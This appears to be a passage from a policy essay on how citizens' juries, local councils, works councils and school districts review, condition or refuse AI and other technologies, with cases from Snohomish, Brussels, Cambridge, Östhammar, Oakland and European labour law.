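Facilitators keep the discussion on the subject, so they also decide what counts as relevant. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on its own use of AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one member found the facilitators "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental impact of data centres. The facilitators wanted to focus on what the county directly controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own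 time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them as an appendix.

The voting rule can decide close questions. In Snohomish, a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace a whole department, received 79%. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of passing. An 80% threshold makes the recommendations that pass harder to dismiss, but it also lets six of 29 members block one. If a technology will go ahead unless the jury objects, a high threshold makes it harder for the jury to stop it.

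Swiss members watched the organisers edit the final wording of the report on a large screen. Nesta, the British foundation that ran the neurotechnology jury, analysed the transcripts and wrote the report itself. It published some vote counts but described most opinions with words such as "many" and "several", so readers can't tell exactly how divided the jurors were.

The authority decides what to do with the jury's proposals. Before the assembly in Snohomish began, the council agreed to receive its proposals and respond to them, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. An editorial in the local newspaper, The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, expected the council to explain which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. An authority that has made no such promise can ignore the jury's proposals.

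### A Brussels jury on rationing electricity

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a jury they helped design on an AI system that did not yet exist. The system would decide which households in Brussels got electricity, and how much, during a brownout (a partial shortage of power). The researchers wanted to know what conditions residents would set before anyone built it.

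An outside organisation ran the jury. Online and street campaigns produced about 100 candidates, and an algorithm drew 20 of them to match the population. The lottery therefore included only people who had already volunteered, some of them because they were interested in AI. The jury met for three eight-hour weekend sessions. Although the researchers paid the jurors, only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

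The jurors spent about a third of their time learning. They heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar and received a folder of reading to take home. The researchers left out members of local energy-sharing groups, who could also have spoken, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

The jurors ranked types of household and the values the system should respect. They also wrote utopian or dystopian short stories about a future with the system and illustrated them with an image generator. In one exercise they had to decide which of two fictional households should get electricity, knowing very little about either. The jurors argued from solidarity, vulnerability and fairness, and the discussion became emotional. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded that some of these choices may be too complex to leave to AI.

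The jury ended with seven conditions. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people
- check a household's situation before cutting it off
- exclude certain data that could lead to discrimination
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- give access to its algorithms, in ordinary language, so that others can audit them
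- take users' objections into account.

Some of these conditions conflict. A system that favours disadvantaged people has to identify them, which may require data on income or illness that the jury did not want it to collect. The jurors could hardly resolve this conflict because nobody had designed the system. They repeatedly asked what data it would use and how it would make decisions, but the researchers had no definite answers.

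The jury also could not easily have refused the system. Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman report this and admit that the seven conditions resemble the abstract principles that experts usually produce. Their candour makes the paper more useful than most organisers' reports, but the jury is not evidence that residents of Brussels would accept the system.

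### What other assemblies on AI decided

The table compares the Brussels jury with three other recent ones. The British jury was about neurotechnology, but it also considered the algorithms that interpret people's brain signals.

| Jury | Size and length | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 20 selected, 9 at the last session; three days | What conditions should govern an AI system that rations electricity? | Seven conditions |
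| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 people; four days | Members chose the issues themselves | 20 proposals |
| United Kingdom, March 2026 | 20 people; three online sessions | How can we benefit from neurotechnology while managing the risks? | Restrictions and safeguards, but no blanket ban |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 people; three weekends | How should the county use AI? | 35 recommendations |

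The Snohomish assembly may have lost members too. The organiser's page, National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, lists 40 residents at the start, while KNKX reported 29. The members saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked why they were there if the county had already made its choices. No county employee gave evidence, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. This kept officials from influencing the members, who therefore could not question the people who run the systems.

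The assembly recommended that humans always make the final decision, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. Hillary Moralez, a member who had hoped to "just stop everything", told KNKX that she now understood this was "completely not an option".

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the neurotechnology jury to inform its guidance for developers. Most jurors opposed a blanket ban, which they compared to banning the internet. They were comfortable with devices that help people sleep or warn tired drivers, but strongly opposed using brain data for advertising, and many opposed using it to monitor employees' productivity. In one vote, each juror divided ten points among six safeguards that Nesta had listed, which did not include a ban. The three safeguards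 that regulators or lawmakers could impose received the most points. The ICO had yet to issue its guidance in August 2026, according to *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The Swiss assembly asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. It also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. The assembly was not officially commissioned, and its report commits the organisers only to publicising the proposals and exploring how to use them.

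The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a related one-day event in Scotland, brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. It was not a citizens' jury, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a stakeholder assembly and does not mention selection by lot. One of the event's main recommendations was that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

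None of these bodies refused AI outright, but most had little opportunity to do so. The Brussels researchers ruled out the question of refusal, the British jury voted on a list of options that did not include a ban, and the Snohomish assembly considered tools already in use. The Swiss assembly is better evidence that people prefer conditions to refusal, because its members chose their own issues and could have called for a halt, but one assembly run by an AI research centre is not enough to establish this. The juries also refused particular uses, since a rule that humans always make the final decision forbids fully automated decisions, however accurate they are.

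### Where a verdict gets its force

A citizens' jury could get its power from a law, a promise or politics. The AI & Democracy Foundation has collected laws that give such bodies a formal role. The collection, *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026), records clauses on how each process is designed separately from those that make it binding. This matters because a law can oblige a government to convene a jury without obliging it to follow the verdict, or even respond to it.

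*Exploring Democratic AI Governance* examined legislative frameworks in the European Union, Brazil and Canada and found no robust, explicit mechanism for citizens to deliberate, although Brazil's bill contained some promising provisions. A jury's rejection of an AI system is therefore usually only advisory. It would carry somewhat more weight in Snohomish, where the council has promised to respond and would have to defend ignoring it.

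The Shin-Kori panel had no legal power either, but the president had promised to obey it. Moon Jae-in had campaigned on halting the two reactors. After the decision to stop work met with protests, his government referred the question to the panel and promised to follow the result "no matter what", The Korea Times (2017) reported. The reactors were 29.5% complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. The operating company expected a three-month suspension to cost about another 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

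Critics had complained that stopping work in advance put pressure on the panel to reject the reactors, but on 20 October 2017 the committee announced that 59.5% of the panel wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted to stop it permanently. President Moon accepted the result even though it went against his own policy, and construction restarted. This is strong evidence that a promise can give a jury real influence.

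Moon still got part of what he wanted. In the same survey, 53.2% of the panel wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run, and Moon confirmed that the government would allow no new reactors. A government can keep its promise more easily when the verdict is partly in its favour.

A later Korean panel shows that a large majority does not guarantee acceptance. In 2020, 81.4% of a 145-member panel supported more nuclear waste storage at the Wolseong power station, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The members came from the city of Gyeongju, which includes the towns nearest the plant. Civic groups in Ulsan, a neighbouring city, boycotted the process. The organisers denied any unfairness but accepted that Ulsan's residents were also stakeholders whose views still needed to be sought.

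South Australia's government showed no similar deference to its 2016 jury. The jury considered a proposal to earn money by importing 138,000 tonnes of high-level nuclear waste, according to Green's article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*. About 350 jurors met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. Two-thirds decided that the state should not take the waste "under any circumstances". Their report cited economics, safety, distrust and a lack of consent, particularly among Aboriginal people. The state premier, Jay Weatherill, responded that the debate was not over and that all community views must count (The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016)).

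The plan collapsed anyway. The leader of the opposition declared it dead the following week, and some months later Weatherill also called it dead, according to an article reposted on the activist site linksunten. The head of the state's main business group credited both "the Liberals and the citizens' jury". It is impossible to tell whether the verdict would have stopped the plan if the opposition had supported it. Green argues that the government set up the jury to manufacture support. If that was the aim, it failed badly, perhaps because the jurors heard so many witnesses and were asked a question they could answer with "no".

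All three nuclear panels considered a specific project and gave a clear answer, so everyone could see whether the government complied. The AI juries mostly produced lists of conditions for systems that were already in use or did not exist. A council that receives 35 recommendations can adopt the 20 cheapest and truthfully say it accepted most of them, which makes it harder to notice when it ignores the rest.

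### When the system changes after the jury has gone home

A government can ask a jury once whether to finish a reactor, but an AI system may behave differently after its next update. A jury that has disbanded cannot notice the change or withdraw its approval. The Brussels jury, by contrast, met before there was a system to examine. One remedy would be to hold one jury early, to decide whether anyone should build the system and for what purpose, and another before launch, to examine the finished product. Pop Stefanija and Heyman also suggest that their process could produce a more useful discussion if repeated with a more mature technology.

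A jury can also set conditions that apply after it has disbanded. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit finds an error rate above 15%, though others thought 5% more appropriate. Such a rule works without another meeting, but it requires an auditor and covers only problems the jury foresaw. An error-rate limit, for example, would not block an update that sent residents' data to a new supplier but left the error rate unchanged.

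Recalling the same jurors would preserve what they had learned, but many would not return. The Brussels jury lost more than half its selected members over three sessions. If 60% of a 40-person assembly came back each year, 24 people would attend the first recall and about 14 the second, and those who returned would probably be the keenest. A fresh jury would be more representative but would have to learn everything again. Snohomish's assembly took around 40 hours, so no county could convene one for every software update.

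A standing panel could meet more often and follow a system over time. But its members would get to know the officials and suppliers they dealt with, and might gradually lose the independence that made them useful. Replacing a third of the members by lot each year would limit this while keeping some experience. The panel could review routine changes and call a full jury when a system was given a new purpose or began to affect different people.

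Snohomish's assembly recommended a permanent "human oversight board" that would classify the county's AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them. This answers much of the objection, but the community members would share the board with independent technical experts and county employees. They could defer to the specialists, as lay members often do on research ethics boards, unless they had enough seats and their own source of advice. The board would also need the power to suspend a system, since an audit alone would not stop the county from using it.

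## Local authorities that can refuse a technology

A citizens' jury depends on a government to act on its verdict, but a city council or school district can refuse a technology itself. Its members rarely know more about the technology than jurors do, and they have many other decisions to make. Some councils refer the question to a group with more time, then choose whether to follow its advice.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

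In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They often grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and critics feared that a modified strain might escape and infect people. The laboratory would be rated P3, the second-strictest of the four containment levels set by the National Institutes of Health. Several of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan.

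Scheffler (2025) explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Massachusetts cities had broad powers to ban anything they judged a danger to public health. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, argued that a laboratory connected to the city's sewers might be such a danger. The state's highest court later upheld this kind of power in a case about toxic chemicals, finding that federal law did not stop a city from setting stricter health rules and that the city did not have to give its reasons.

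The Distillations podcast *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) replays parts of the council's hearings. Vellucci demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no honest scientist could give. Another councillor, David Clem, asked better questions. When the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne said that no recombinant DNA experiment was known to have produced a dangerous organism, Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne replied that the probability was extremely low, and Clem told him that this didn't answer the question. Clem later said that he couldn't evaluate the scientific risk, so he had looked at how scientists wrote the safety guidelines. He objected that people with a stake in the research were also regulating it.

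Vellucci wanted to stop all the work for two years. The council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to the P3 moratorium at the council's request. The council's veto therefore delayed the work partly because the universities cooperated. The council extended the moratorium twice, and The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months.

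The council used the time to get advice from a new Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He appointed local residents instead, and let them hire consultants with his approval and obtain the universities' laboratory designs.

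The first chair, who was also the acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. Some had closer ties to the subject. One was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, and another, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic aligned with Science for the People, which had criticised the research.

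The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. In comments printed with Park and Thacher (1977), *Dealing With Experts*, Krimsky recalled that many assurances of safety rested on analogy or very little data. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory.

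In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The most important required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. A lay body can therefore impose a demanding technical condition by adopting one that experts elsewhere have already proposed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule strict enough for P4 work, but he still praised the board, as did George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research.

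The council followed the board's advice almost completely. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which passed 9–0, also banned the most hazardous experiments. It required laboratories to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and put a community representative on their own safety committees. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. The city now had a binding veto over part of the research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade work the NIH allowed.

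The board's success had limits. Its task was to assess risks to public health, so it left the wider ethics of genetic engineering to others. The geneticist George Church, who worked in the field at the time, told the Crimson that the debate had almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse. Leber (2025) argues in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* that historians and activists have turned Cambridge into a model of public participation, although the events were less revolutionary than this suggests. The warning is fair because the board mostly endorsed rules that scientists had written. But it first questioned scientists for months, and it added requirements that some researchers disliked.

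The city then nearly lost its new power. Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance repealed the rules by accident, and by 1979 the committee meant to enforce them had lost too many members to function. The city revived the committee in 1980 because the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory there.

### Östhammar and Sweden's nuclear waste

Swedish municipalities can veto some large projects. According to World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*, the government had to consult two municipalities before approving a permanent repository for the country's spent nuclear fuel, and either could refuse. Östhammar would host the repository, and Oskarshamn a plant to seal the fuel in canisters.

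Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the government could override a municipality's veto of a nuclear waste facility if the project was of the utmost national importance. It could not do so if another site was more suitable, or if a suitable site existed in a municipality that was likely to accept the facility.

Östhammar has about 22,400 inhabitants and could hardly have paid for its own review of a repository 500 metres underground. Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund, which the nuclear industry pays into, reimbursed municipalities for assessing the project and informing residents. The municipality chose its own advisers, although the applicant's industry paid for them.

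The municipality also had a long time to prepare. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (2007) describes how the waste company, SKB, wrote to every Swedish municipality in the early 1990s seeking volunteers, and later concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. SKB chose the Östhammar site in 2009 and applied for a permit in 2011. The council approved the plans on 13 October 2020 by 38 votes to seven, with three abstentions, according to NucNet's *Municipality Approves Repository Plans* (2020).

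Some councillors thought even this was too soon. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* reports that they asked why the council would not wait for a review of results from a long-running experiment, or for the government to ask its opinion. The council gave what MKG calls an unreserved yes, and the government issued the permit in January 2022.

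The vote matched local opinion. In a poll earlier in 2020, 82% of respondents in the municipality supported the repository, according to the British government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*. Residents had lived beside a nuclear power station since 1980 and may have understood the risks better than most people. They also had economic reasons to say yes. A presentation by Östhammar Municipality (2024) lists the power station and SKB among the municipality's largest private employers. The vote and the poll are strong evidence of consent, but weaker evidence that an impartial body would have judged the repository safe.

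According to the same presentation, the municipality wants clear conditions before it makes a veto decision, and it wants to take part in decisions until the site finally closes. Its veto is poorly suited to the second aim because it applies to the government's decision on the permit, while SKB will need decades to build and fill the repository.

### Oakland and licence-plate cameras

Oakland, California, is one of several American cities whose ordinances require the council to approve surveillance technology before the police or another department can use it. The department first writes a report on the technology's likely impact and a policy on how staff may use it. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both documents and makes a non-binding recommendation to the council, which then votes on whether to approve the technology.

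The commission has nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council as a whole and one for the mayor. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists two seats as vacant in September 2025. Members assess whether a technology's benefits to the community outweigh its costs and whether the city has safeguarded civil liberties. They do not oppose every technology, and the commission's minutes record a motion in April 2026 to recommend another police technology to the council (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

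In autumn 2025 the Oakland police wanted a new contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars. They also wanted to connect private cameras to the system, which required a new policy. The commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October. It was worried about data-sharing and doubted that the company could protect sensitive information, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025).

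At first the commission's view prevailed. When a council committee considered the contract in November, more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them against it. The committee split 2–2 after three hours, so the contract did not advance, Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported. Two commissioners had resigned the week before, and one then sued the police department, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*.

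The full council took up the contract anyway and approved it 7–1 in December. Flock's own account, *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025), credits a coalition that included Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Opponents also organised, and the Stop Flock Coalition's *Tell City Council* claims that residents sent more than 5,000 letters.

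The council did attach conditions. Particle News' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, a rule that two people must approve any new data-sharing, quarterly independent audits, and a new tender within 18 months. These address the commission's worry about data-sharing, so its advice may have had some effect even though the council rejected its conclusion. But hundreds of residents had raised the same worry, and nobody can tell whether the commission or the residents persuaded the councillors.

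The commission kept a role after the vote, reviewing the police department's annual report on the cameras in June 2026. By July the police wanted to expand the reasons for which officers could search the data, and residents urged the council to refuse. One resident, in comments collected on City of Oakland's *OPD Surveillance Technology*, wrote that the city's 290 cameras had scanned more than 638 million plates in 2025. Under an ordinance that covers changes of use, the police can make new requests after the first vote, and the council can refuse them. Östhammar's veto does not give a council that second chance to refuse.

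Mountain View, another Californian city, ended its Flock contract after an audit found that federal agencies could access its camera data without the local police department's knowledge, according to a caption in Gokhale (2025), *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*. Councillors could act on this finding without understanding the software, but an auditor had to uncover it first. Oakland's quarterly audits could have the same effect if the auditors have full access to the system and the council is willing to act on what they find.

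### Two school districts ban student AI

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). The moratorium covers almost 600,000 children, from pre-kindergarten to eighth grade (about age 14). High schools may still run selected pilots and must teach students about AI. Hours later, the Los Angeles school district banned students of all ages from using generative AI on its devices for the 2026–27 school year.

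Both policies grew out of parents' concern about technology in schools, according to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Both cities made their decisions first and will do the main study afterwards. News From The States reported that New York officials said the pause would give them time to examine AI's effects, and that a committee in Los Angeles will recommend rules for later years. Cambridge also stopped the work before investigating, but it gave the investigation to a named board with a defined task and a few months to finish.

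A pause is defensible when the evidence is unclear. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes studies in which AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. But a blanket ban blocks both uses. New York's exceptions for high schools are more selective, and its pilots could produce some of the missing evidence, though only about older students.

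A school district is also the deployer, so it can refuse a product by not using it. But refusing may not achieve much. Klein writes that a ban is very difficult to carry out because suppliers are building AI into many of the digital tools students already use. The Los Angeles rule covers the district's own devices, so a student can still open a chatbot on a phone at home. Before that rule, the district banned ChatGPT, later allowed it, then launched its own chatbot and shut it down, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle with Classroom AI Policy*.

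### Time, advice and pressure

| Authority | Time to decide | Source of advice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Seven months | Lay board that heard both sides and could hire consultants | Extra safeguards, with fines and closure for breaches |
| Östhammar | Nine years from application to vote | Its own experts, paid for from an industry fund | None attached to the approval |
| Oakland | About two months from the commission's vote to the council's | Appointed privacy commission | Limits on data-sharing, audits and a new tender |
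| New York and Los Angeles schools | Ban first, study afterwards | Parents' concerns; a committee in Los Angeles will report later | New York allows some high school uses |

More time to prepare did not always lead to tougher conditions. Östhammar had by far the longest and attached none, perhaps because SKB had already addressed its main concerns. Oakland's council added several conditions within weeks, under pressure from a public campaign.

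Cambridge's board got much of its advice free because famous scientists were eager to argue against each other before it. Park and Thacher, who wrote for Science for the People's magazine, thought this opposition was a major reason the board took a critical approach. If no experts opposed a technology, a council would have to pay someone to look for problems.

Campaigning affects elected councillors more than the people they appoint. Cambridge's board wrote that its broad membership kept members from worrying about whether the universities would lose money or researchers. Vellucci, who had to win elections, came to see biotechnology as a source of tax revenue. Before a vote on another company's laboratory in 1982, he privately told its chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but that he wanted the company there. Oakland's councillors had business owners and civil rights groups on both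 sides of the argument. Appointed bodies are better protected from this pressure, but they are easier for the council to ignore.

### Whether refusal moves the cost elsewhere

A local refusal may send the technology, and its risks, to another town. The Cambridge case offers some support for this objection. Scheffler reports that some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space as far away as New York. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founding member of Biogen, feared that the city's rules would delay the work and ran important cloning experiments at a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. In California, biotechnology companies favoured towns that were lenient or indifferent.

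Supporters of local rules can reply that the industry came back. Biogen's internal documents describe Cambridge as the place where "the battle […] has been fought", whereas neighbouring towns might still impose any rules they liked. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted an annual review of its permit, because it did not want to spend millions on a site it might lose. Feldman and Lowe (2008) likewise argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the strict ordinance created an unexpectedly business-friendly environment. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city (Cambridge Day, 2026).

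The reply is persuasive about stable conditions, but less so about refusal. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so it might have come to Cambridge without the ordinance. The neighbouring city of Somerville, which had no rules, refused a permit to a company called the Genetics Institute and seemed ready to ban the research. The company gave up, opened in Boston and then moved to Cambridge. Somerville's residents avoided the laboratory, but the work continued a few kilometres away.

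Nuclear waste also has to be kept somewhere. Oskarshamn already stores Sweden's spent fuel, so a refusal in Östhammar would have left it there for longer, and Oskarshamn's residents had no vote on that refusal. Approval can also impose risks on outsiders. When people asked about the danger to Cambridge, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee replied that visitors came to the university from everywhere, so an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. He meant to play down the city's special claim to decide, but if he was right, people in Somerville and Boston had almost as much at stake in the council's vote as Cambridge residents and no say in it.

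## Who supplies and pays for the expertise

Cambridge's review board got free advice from eminent scientists, but few works councils or patient panels can expect the same. A body that wants an independent view of a piece of software usually needs an expert who charges a fee. Whoever pays may also want a say in which expert is chosen and how much they examine.

### Germany: an expert on terms the employer accepts

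A German works council can call on an outside expert at the company's expense under section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act. On most subjects the council must show that it needs one, and the employer can reply that the company's own IT staff could answer the council's questions. A 2021 reform, which the government proposed in the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 271/21* (2021), removed that argument in cases involving AI by treating the expert as necessary.

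The council must still agree the details with the employer first, in practice the person, the task and the fee. An employer who objects to the daily rate can therefore delay the help without disputing the council's right to it. The Act also lets the two sides agree on a permanent AI expert, so that they only have to settle these details once. Such an expert would get to know the company's systems, but would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the employer.

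The council can demand any documents it needs for its work, and the employer must normally provide knowledgeable employees to answer questions. Experts must keep the company's trade secrets, so the employer has less excuse for withholding documents. But the same duty may prevent an expert who finds a fault in a supplier's software from warning another council that is considering the same software.

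If a dispute reaches the conciliation board, the council can also appoint a specialist to the board. The specialist then votes on the award as well as advising. By then, however, negotiations have failed and the employer may already have signed a contract with the supplier.

BVAU, an association of in-house employment lawyers, objected to the 2021 reform because of its cost. It argued that companies already put immense effort into agreements whose only purpose was to rule out the use of performance data, and that an unconditional right to experts would add to this. It suggested instead that an employer could end the council's right to refuse a system by making a binding promise not to use it for monitoring. That would save money on harmless tools, but someone would still have to check what the system records, and the council might need an expert to do it.

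The presumption covers only AI, so the two sides have a reason to argue about what counts as AI. If an employer persuades the council that a program is ordinary automation, the stricter test applies again. The share of council members who reported such a dispute rose from 22% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, who suggest the cost of experts as one possible cause.

### France: an expert who comes with the consultation

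A French works council can appoint an expert on new technology without the employer's agreement. According to a table from the regional labour authority DREETS PACA, the expert must be officially approved, and the employer pays 80% of the bill and the council 20%.

French Business Law's *Article L2315-80* requires the employer to pay the expert's full fee if the council's operating budget is too small and the council has not moved a surplus from that budget into social and cultural activities during the previous three years. A council that spent its surplus on a staff outing could therefore be unable to afford an expert. The council can also hire any adviser it likes to prepare its work, if it pays the whole fee.

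Under *Article L2315-81 of the French Labour Code* (French Business Law), the expert must tell the employer the expected cost, scope and duration of the work, and approved experts have free access to the company. Appointing an expert adds a month to the consultation, so a council that mainly wants delay has a reason to appoint one even if it expects to learn little.

When parliament debated the cost rules, Fiat, Autain and colleagues argued in *Amendement No 299* that the 20% share weakened councils already short of money. Another group of MPs, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, cited labour ministry figures for the health and safety committees that councils have since absorbed. About 26,000 committees commissioned around 1,300 expert reports a year, an average of one per committee every 20 years. The average doesn't show how many committees faced a project that justified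 a report, but it gives little reason to think they called in experts at every opportunity.

The council has a right to an expert on new technology only when the company has to consult it. Since 2025, French courts have repeatedly had to decide whether AI tools require that consultation.

| Date | Court | Tool | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nanterre | Several AI applications in a pilot lasting months | Suspended until consultation was complete |
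| July 2025 | Créteil | Infopro's writing and transcription tools | Suspended until consultation was complete |
| September 2025 | Paris | France Télévisions' updated HR chatbot and new generative AI platform | No consultation on the chatbot; platform suspended |
| January 2026 | Nanterre | Two programs replacing older skills software | Consultation required |
| February 2026 | Paris | Copilot 365, in a four-month voluntary trial | No consultation required |
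| May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | A media company's ChatGPT policy and in-house writing assistant | Suspended until consultation was complete |

The courts have increasingly looked at a tool's effects. In the January case, the old software already used AI and the new programs did little more. The judge still required consultation because the company planned to extend them to all staff and use the data in annual reviews (CMS, *Déploiement de l'IA*). In May, the appeal court added that a technology can be new to a company even if it is common elsewhere, and that it makes no difference if some employees had already used AI on their own initiative (Flichy Grangé).

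Councils have had less success in getting experts. In the Copilot case, the council tried to force a consultation by appointing an expert, and lost both the consultation and the expert. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* criticises the September ruling for ordering consultation on the France Télévisions platform even though the judge accepted that nobody yet knew its precise effects. On this view, a council must identify a foreseeable risk before it requests consultation, and cannot rely on a later expert report to justify the request.

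This reasoning has some merit, because about 800 employees had used the platform for months and could have reported any problems. But if the rule were applied strictly, some councils would need an expert to prove that they were entitled to one, and they would have to pay for that first opinion themselves.

Litigation also delays the expert help. In the first Nanterre case, the council sued in June 2024 and management opened a consultation in late September, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*. The court did not halt the tools until February 2025.

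### Couriers and the 250-worker threshold

About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign their jobs and set their pay (Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The EU's Platform Work Directive is meant to give these workers' representatives access to experts. Article 13 requires platforms to consult the representatives on decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated monitoring or decision-making (EUR-Lex). The representatives may choose an expert if they need one to examine the matter and form an opinion.

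The platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned and the cost is proportionate. Governments may limit how often representatives can ask for an expert, provided the help remains effective. Even with an expert's help, the representatives can only give an opinion and have no veto.

The threshold refers to workers, whom the directive distinguishes from self-employed people using the same app. A platform with 3,000 self-employed couriers and 200 employees might therefore not have to pay for an expert. Representatives of the self-employed have certain rights over personal data and automated decisions, but no right to an expert. Where workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them in writing.

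Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four did so (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline, and Haász also lists Lithuania (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A directive normally binds a private company only through national law, so representatives in most other countries probably cannot yet make a platform pay for an expert.

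### Staff, shared advisers, training and notices

Other lay bodies get help without hiring an expert for each dispute. The table gives the usual pattern for each source of help, though local rules vary.

| Source of help | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | When it arrives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German council's expert | Council, with employer's agreement | Employer | Documents and employees | Once both sides agree terms | Argument over fee, person or what counts as AI |
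| French council's expert | Council, from approved experts | Employer 80%, council 20% | Free access to the company | During consultation | No duty to consult, so no expert |
| Platform workers' expert | Their representatives | Platform with over 250 workers | Left to national law | During consultation | Late laws; self-employed left out |
| Permanent staff | Host institution | Host institution | Continuous | From the start | Loyalty to the host |
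| Consultant to a US research ethics board | Board | Usually the institution | Study file | When the board asks | Board overlooks the gap in its knowledge |
| Joint technical committee | Both sides | Deployer | Working system | Before negotiations | Deployer's specialists dominate |
| Union or public pool | Pool assigns an adviser | Dues or public money | Whatever the body can share | When an adviser is free | Queues; standard advice |
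| Training | Members or deployer | Usually the deployer | None to the system itself | Before a case arises | Too general |
| Notice under the EU AI Act | Nobody | Deployer | Employer's notice | Before use | Nobody to interpret it |

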